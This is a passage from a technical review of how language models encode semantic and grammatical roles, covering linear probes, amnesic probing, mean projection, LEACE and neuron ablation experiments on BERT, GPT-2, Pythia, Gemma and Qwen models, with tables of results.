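Models still make errors under harder conditions. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models answer questions about a sentence while working on a second task. With the second task, models more often denied the literal meaning of implausible sentences, and GPT-4o often failed on passives. They seem to rely more on plausibility when they have a second task to do. People make such errors too. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that on sentences with two clauses nested inside the main one, GPT-5 was right 98 percent of the time and people 32 percent.

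### When outputs and probes disagree

A next-word model's output is itself a linear reading of its last hidden state $h$. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output layer's weights for two words, then, leaving out any constant terms,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid h)}{P(b \mid h)} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h$$

Comparing the probabilities of two words has the same form as applying a linear probe with two labels, except that pretraining has set the weights. BERT applies one small further layer before the comparison. If swapping two arguments changes which word is more probable, the hidden states for the two sentences must differ along $u_a - u_b$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output vectors for the two words. Consistent success on well-controlled swaps therefore proves that role-dependent information reaches the last layer. If a role probe finds nothing in such a model, it was applied in the wrong place or tests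 for the wrong form of information. For example, the hidden states might encode which verb is likely without having a general marker for agents.

In the opposite case, when a probe succeeds but the model's output is wrong, we can conclude much less. The model may not use the role, but it may also lack the event knowledge, lose the information in its last layers, or handle the particular question badly. Abtahi and Maksud found that Qwen3-VL-8B did poorly when asked who was pushing in English passives, but much better when asked whether the same kind of sentence matched a picture. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores roles.

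Agreement between probe results and surprisal doesn't establish that a model's predictions use the information the probes detect. In Lee, Nair and Feldman's study, the larger models generally did better on both measures. This would be expected if the predictions relied on that information, but larger models are better at many things, and the two improvements could be independent. A model might also encode the same role in several places and use only one of them. To find out whether a prediction depends on what the probe detected, researchers have to edit the hidden states.

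## Experiments that erase or alter role information

Models can encode properties that their task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. In a second version, every main clause had a singular subject, and in a third, a singular object. They then froze each encoder and trained a probe for the property that had been held constant. The table gives the accuracy of the probes on one encoder, a recurrent network. Guessing would give 50 percent.

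| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary data | Encoder trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The scores hardly depend on whether the property could have been useful. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When they started with random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 percent, again with almost no difference between the two columns. Another encoder added up word vectors, so it couldn't represent which noun was the object, yet a probe on it scored 74 percent on the object's number. That probe must have relied on something correlated with the object's number, such as plural nouns anywhere in the sentence.

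None of these encoders was a transformer, but a second experiment suggests that the effect is quite general. The researchers trained a recurrent network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, although its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, and networks with larger hidden states encoded it better.

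A language model predicts every kind of word, so information about who did what to whom probably helps with some of its predictions. One way to test whether the model uses the role information a probe has found is to remove that information and see how the predictions change.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a frozen model's hidden states. With two labels, the probe has one direction that matters. Scale it to length 1 and call it $w$.
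2. Remove that direction from every hidden state: $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. Since $w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot h)(w \cdot w) = 0$, the probe now gives the same answer for every word.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states. If it still does better than always choosing the most common label, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe succeeds.
4. Feed the edited states into the rest of the model and measure how many words it still predicts correctly.
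5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions. Only damage beyond this is evidence that the model uses the property.

The repetition in step 3 is necessary because a probe can succeed without using everything that separates the labels. Suppose agents have the average hidden state (2, 1) and patients (−2, −1), but the second number is very noisy. A good probe will rely almost entirely on the first number, so $w$ is roughly (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second probe can still tell agents from patients.

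Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to the last hidden states of BERT-base. For the results in the table, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was about 94 percent.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
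| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance, so BERT wasn't using it, at least at this point in the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to say much about probing in general.

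Grammatical relations, which include subject and object, come closest to semantic roles, but the result for them is nearly useless. The method removed 738 directions, some of them overlapping, from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing a similar number of random directions also wrecked the model.

As a further check, the researchers gave the correct label back as an additional input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy recovered to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.78 percent. For grammatical relations, the procedure had evidently removed other information as well.

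Erasing a property at earlier layers showed that BERT may use it at different layers from those where probes read it most easily. When the words were visible, probes could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer, but erasing this information did the most harm at layer 11. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only towards the final layers. Probe accuracy across layers, such as that reported for semantic roles, is therefore a poor guide to where a model uses the information.

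### Removing less

The damage to other information comes from removing too many directions, and newer methods need to remove far fewer. *Mean projection* removes only the direction of the difference between the average hidden states for two labels. In the example with averages (2, 1) and (−2, −1), removing the direction of (2, 1) makes the averages equal in one step.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. A linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant answer exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. With two labels, the formula reduces to

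$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. Mean projection also moves each state along $d$. LEACE differs in how far it moves them, because it takes into account that some numbers are noisy or carry the same information as others.

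In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives word prediction accuracy after erasure, with the result of random removal in brackets.

| Property erased | Iterative method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
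| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With the iterative method, random removal did more harm than erasure in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the erased information. With mean projection and LEACE, erasure did more harm than random removal in every case. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but erasing them with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 points, not 87. When words were masked and BERT had to rely on context, LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 48.2, while random removal left it at 56.5. The scheme has about 40 kinds of relation, so these results don't isolate the difference between subject and object.

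### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Any one property helps a model predict only some words, so ordinary word prediction is not a sensitive test of whether the model uses that property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a task that requires the property they were testing. They masked "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave it a higher probability than "go". BERT-base does this well, so it must transfer the grammatical number of "boy" to the verb's position.

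Researchers used the iterative method to erase grammatical number from BERT's representations, separately at the noun and at the masked verb, one layer at a time. Erasure lowered accuracy only up to layer 8 at the noun and only after layer 9 at the verb. By the later layers, the noun's number has already reached the verb, and BERT no longer relies on it at the noun, although a linear probe can still recover it there almost perfectly.

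The encodings of number for nouns and verbs also differ. The probe directions for the two were nearly opposite in the first six layers and nearly perpendicular in later ones. Erasing the verbs' directions from nouns, or the nouns' directions from masked verbs, did not harm the prediction. The number of both could be decoded with a probe trained on nouns and verbs together, but erasing that probe's directions from the masked verb had little effect, so the prediction hardly depended on the encoding it detected.

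To trace how information from the noun reaches the masked verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between tokens. Accuracy dropped by at most about 10 points when they stopped only the masked verb from attending to the noun, but by up to about 40 when they stopped all tokens from doing so. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

Role information may move through the model in a similar way. An agent's role could still be readable at the noun after the model has copied it elsewhere, so even if an intervention at one token and one layer has no effect, the model might use the role at many other tokens or layers.

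### Objections to erasure

Erasing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. If most agents in the data are people and most patients are things, the average hidden states of agents and patients differ in animacy, and every method described so far will erase part of that information. Giving the labels back isn't a complete safeguard, since a retrained output layer could use "agent" as a stand-in for the lost animacy. Lasri and colleagues instead applied their edits to the wrong kind of word and found little harm, so the edits weren't generally destructive. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a newer method called SPLINCE makes linear probes fail while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the main task's label. For roles, the simplest remedy is the balanced data that role probes need anyway, because the difference between the agent and patient averages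 then can't come from the nouns.

The model might also never compute states like the edited ones, so bad predictions may only be due to the later layers receiving unusual input. The random control is meant to address this, and small edits reduce the risk. With the words visible, hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 with their originals after LEACE, compared with 0.31 for grammatical relations after the iterative method.

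The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. In the masked experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing random directions left similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, while LEACE left 0.86 to 0.93. Some of LEACE's extra damage could therefore come from changing the states more. The edits to order codes in lists of facts avoid much of this problem because they replace one value with another that the model also produces.

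Later layers can recover what an earlier edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input unmasked, probes on the following layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The edit blocks linear probes, but later layers aren't linear, and the information may survive in a form that the next layer can make linearly readable again. A model that predicts well after such an edit may therefore still have used the property.

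Belrose and colleagues responded by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the states produced by the earlier edits. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older method with the same guarantee against linear probes raised the error to 3.24, so the measured importance of a property depends partly on the method used to erase it.

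Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers only those trained in the usual way. If a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three agents and 0 for each of three patients, both averages are 0 and the usual training would find nothing, but calling everything below −0.5 an agent is right in five of six cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that equal averages don't rule out a score that ranks one group above the other. If a model binds roles by multiplication and the entity vectors average to zero, agents and patients have the same average state before any erasure, so LEACE would erase nothing.

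### Answering role questions from a frozen model

In these experiments, researchers erased parts of speech, grammatical relations and number. Griffiths and Musolesi worked on semantic roles. They trained four next-word models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them with questions about who did what. Given "Who took a walk?" followed by "The dog took a long walk in the park", the correct answer is "the dog". Two linear functions of each token's hidden state predicted where the answer starts and ends:

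$$s_t = w_{\text{start}} \cdot h_t, \qquad e_t = w_{\text{end}} \cdot h_t$$

The question came before the sentence so that every token of the sentence could attend to it under the causal mask. The scores are F1, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Untrained model | Frozen pretrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
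| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 57 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

For the largest model, pretraining raised the untrained score by 18.6 points, and fine-tuning raised it by another 21.1. The frozen pretrained model therefore achieves 47 percent of the fine-tuned model's gain over the untrained one. For the smallest model, the share is 60 percent because fine-tuning adds less.

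The models were only partly frozen, however. Griffiths and Musolesi kept the attention layers and the position vectors fixed but let the token embeddings change while they trained the probe, because the input format puts a separator token between question and sentence, and the models had never seen it used that way. Embeddings alone can't determine a word's role, but new ones change what the frozen layers receive. Training could, for example, change the embedding of "who" so that the existing attention heads respond to it more usefully. The model would then learn part of the task from the labels, which freezing is meant to prevent.

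A stricter version of the test allowed only the separator's embedding to change. The largest pretrained model scored 31.6 and its untrained counterpart 28.0, a difference of 3.6 points, compared with 18.6 in the looser test. For the model with 18.9 million parameters, the difference was 2.7 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the two smallest models showed no significant difference.

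The strict test may be too demanding, since nothing in pretraining on Wikipedia teaches a model to look for the answer to a question in the next sentence. In this setting, pretraining makes a small contribution to role information in the fixed layers. The larger figure also includes the effect of adaptation.

Models can also guess some of the answers. For example, a model can answer "Where did someone take a walk?" by looking for a phrase that names a place. Only about a fifth of the answers are agents, and the study has no set of reversible sentences to measure how often the models choose correctly between two people.

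### Removing neurons that respond to agents

Griffiths and Musolesi next tested whether the models depend on particular neurons for particular roles. They identified the main directions of variation in the feed-forward network activations, kept those along which roles differed, and selected the neurons that contributed most, up to 20 per layer. They then set these neurons to zero. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they did this after training the probe and without any retraining. The table shows the change in F1 points on questions whose answer is an agent.

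| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

In the smallest model of each family, the readout depends on a few neurons, and removing random neurons doesn't have the same effect. It is less certain that those neurons encode agents. In one model the researchers trained themselves, the agent neurons were concentrated in the first two layers, where a word's state still mostly reflects the word itself. Neurons that respond to words for people would also meet the selection criterion, and removing them would also hurt answers like "the waiter".

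Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models distribute role information more widely. The fading effect in two families fits this, as does a second experiment in which they switched off whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. It took 11.3 of 24 components to account for 80 percent of the total effect in GPT-2 Small, and 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. But these are similar shares, 47 and 44 percent, so the difference is mostly that the larger model has more components. In GPT-2, the effect for neurons that respond to time expressions also grew rather than faded with size, from −0.5 in the small model to −3.9 in the medium one.

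In the 57-million-parameter model, removing the agent neurons even raised the score on agents by 14.4 points. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run, the model was fine-tuned after the removal, and the score before the removal was under 10.

### Roles outside the vocabulary subspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which was also trained to follow instructions. They studied a small part of the hidden state, the *vocabulary subspace*. It is defined using a technique from a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in which changing the hidden state raises that word's output score on average. A handful of these directions can approximate a hidden state, which gives a readable list of words. The list doesn't show who did what to whom, but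 Dawlah and colleagues asked whether the subspace contains roles anyway.

After each sentence, the model had to complete an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?" For one family of four sentences, the researchers report these probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | 0.994 | 0.0002 | 8.75 |
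| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | 0.995 | 0.0002 | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

The model names the right person every time, though with much less confidence when the doctor is the patient.

They then trained linear probes on one layer of each network, about three quarters of the way through. The first table shows results for probes on the sentence's final token, trained and tested on the same pairs of people. Random guessing would score 0.5.

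| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Hidden state without the vocabulary part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Vocabulary subspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Nearly all linearly readable role information lies outside the vocabulary subspace. A method that shows only part of a model's hidden state can miss distinctions the model represents elsewhere.

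The high scores in the first row don't carry over to new people. When the researchers left one pair, such as driver and passenger, out of training and tested the probe on it, accuracy at the final token fell to 0.283, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probe's setup, and the labels are a likely cause. As in Denning and colleagues' experiment, the label refers to an arbitrary one of the two people, so a probe on the final token can learn a rule for each training pair but can't tell which rule applies to a new one. With only three pairs, an unlucky choice of labels could produce a score far above or below 0.5. The 0.98 therefore shows that the final state encodes which of two familiar people acted, but not that these models have a general marker for agents.

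The label has a natural meaning at the token of the person in question. Probes on the full state at that token transferred to new pairs with accuracies of 0.594, 0.644 and 0.601 in the three models, while probes on the vocabulary subspace reached only 0.510 to 0.524.

Because of the causal mask, the state at the first noun of an active or passive sentence can't depend on the words that follow, so a probe can only guess that noun's role. If the same is true of the other constructions, half of the cases are guesses and even a perfect probe would average 0.75. Accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644 would then be better than they look, because they correspond to about 0.69 to 0.79 on the cases where a probe doesn't have to guess.

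### Pushing and removing

To test for use, Dawlah and colleagues added a direction to the hidden state that was supposed to make a person more agent-like, or subtracted it to make the person more patient-like. Let $L$ be the log of the ratio in the table of probabilities and $G$ the gap between the two roles:

$$G = L_{\text{agent}} - L_{\text{patient}}$$

For the doctor, this gap is $8.56 - (-1.69) = 10.25$, averaged over both positions. If an edit turned every doctor into an agent, the two terms would move closer to each other and the gap would shrink. If it only made "doctor" a more likely answer, both terms would rise by the same amount and the gap would not change.

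The edits did the latter. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards the agent raised the log ratio by 0.94, pushing in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.99, and pushing in a random direction barely changed it. But the gap changed no more than it did after a push towards someone who wasn't in the sentence. This held in all three models, though in Qwen the pushes also failed to steer the answer consistently.

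This is weak evidence that the models don't use roles in the way the experiment assumed, partly because of how the researchers chose the direction. They averaged the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores over sentences with either role. A direction computed this way favours a name as an answer, so it isn't surprising that it does little else. They also tried the difference between the average agent and patient states, but this was too unstable to use at the final token.

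The other reason is that the editing method failed a test of its strength. To check that their edits could change what a model represents, Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the vocabulary parts of two words, for example replacing the "doctor" part with the "nurse" part. The probability of the replacement should have risen by at least 0.05, but it rose by only 0.0012, 0.0048 and 0.0001. The method's failure to exchange the roles of two people may therefore mean only that it is too weak. They accept that the result fits both explanations.

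Removing the vocabulary subspace had a clearer effect. For each sentence, the researchers zeroed the hidden state's components along its ten most active word directions. They measured the effect as the relative loss in performance on role questions minus the relative loss on a memory question about which participant fitted a professional description, so that general harm to the model cancels out.

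| Edit at the person's token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Loss specific to roles | Same, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the edit specifically harmed role answers, and the result held up with three versions of the technique for finding word directions. Qwen showed no such harm, even though the edit changed its hidden states about five times as much as a random edit did. In Gemma-3-12B, the loss looks as large as in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but accuracy on the memory question also fell, and the comparison failed a condition the researchers had set in advance. The result for that model is therefore undecided, and at least one of the three models showed harm specific to role answers. No model showed a specific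 loss at the final token. Gemma-3-27B-IT is both the largest Gemma model and the only one trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether size or instruction training explains its result.

Removing a subspace can harm role answers even when a probe finds no roles in it, possibly because the subspace holds information that the model uses to work out roles, such as the sentence's voice. The words that the technique listed most prominently for Gemma-3-27B-IT included "Passive", "noun" and "pronoun". As in the exclusive-or example, voice alone doesn't reveal who acted, so a linear probe for roles would miss it. Whether or not this explains the result, the first noun's state must hold some information of this kind, because the model uses that state at later tokens to work out who acted.

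Dawlah and colleagues propose a better positive control for the steering experiment, which is to copy in the hidden state from the same place in a sentence with the opposite roles. That state is natural, because the model computed it, and it is known to belong to the other role assignment. The edit would have to come after the verb. Copying the state of "doctor" from "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" into "The doctor treated the lawyer" would change nothing, because the two states are the same.
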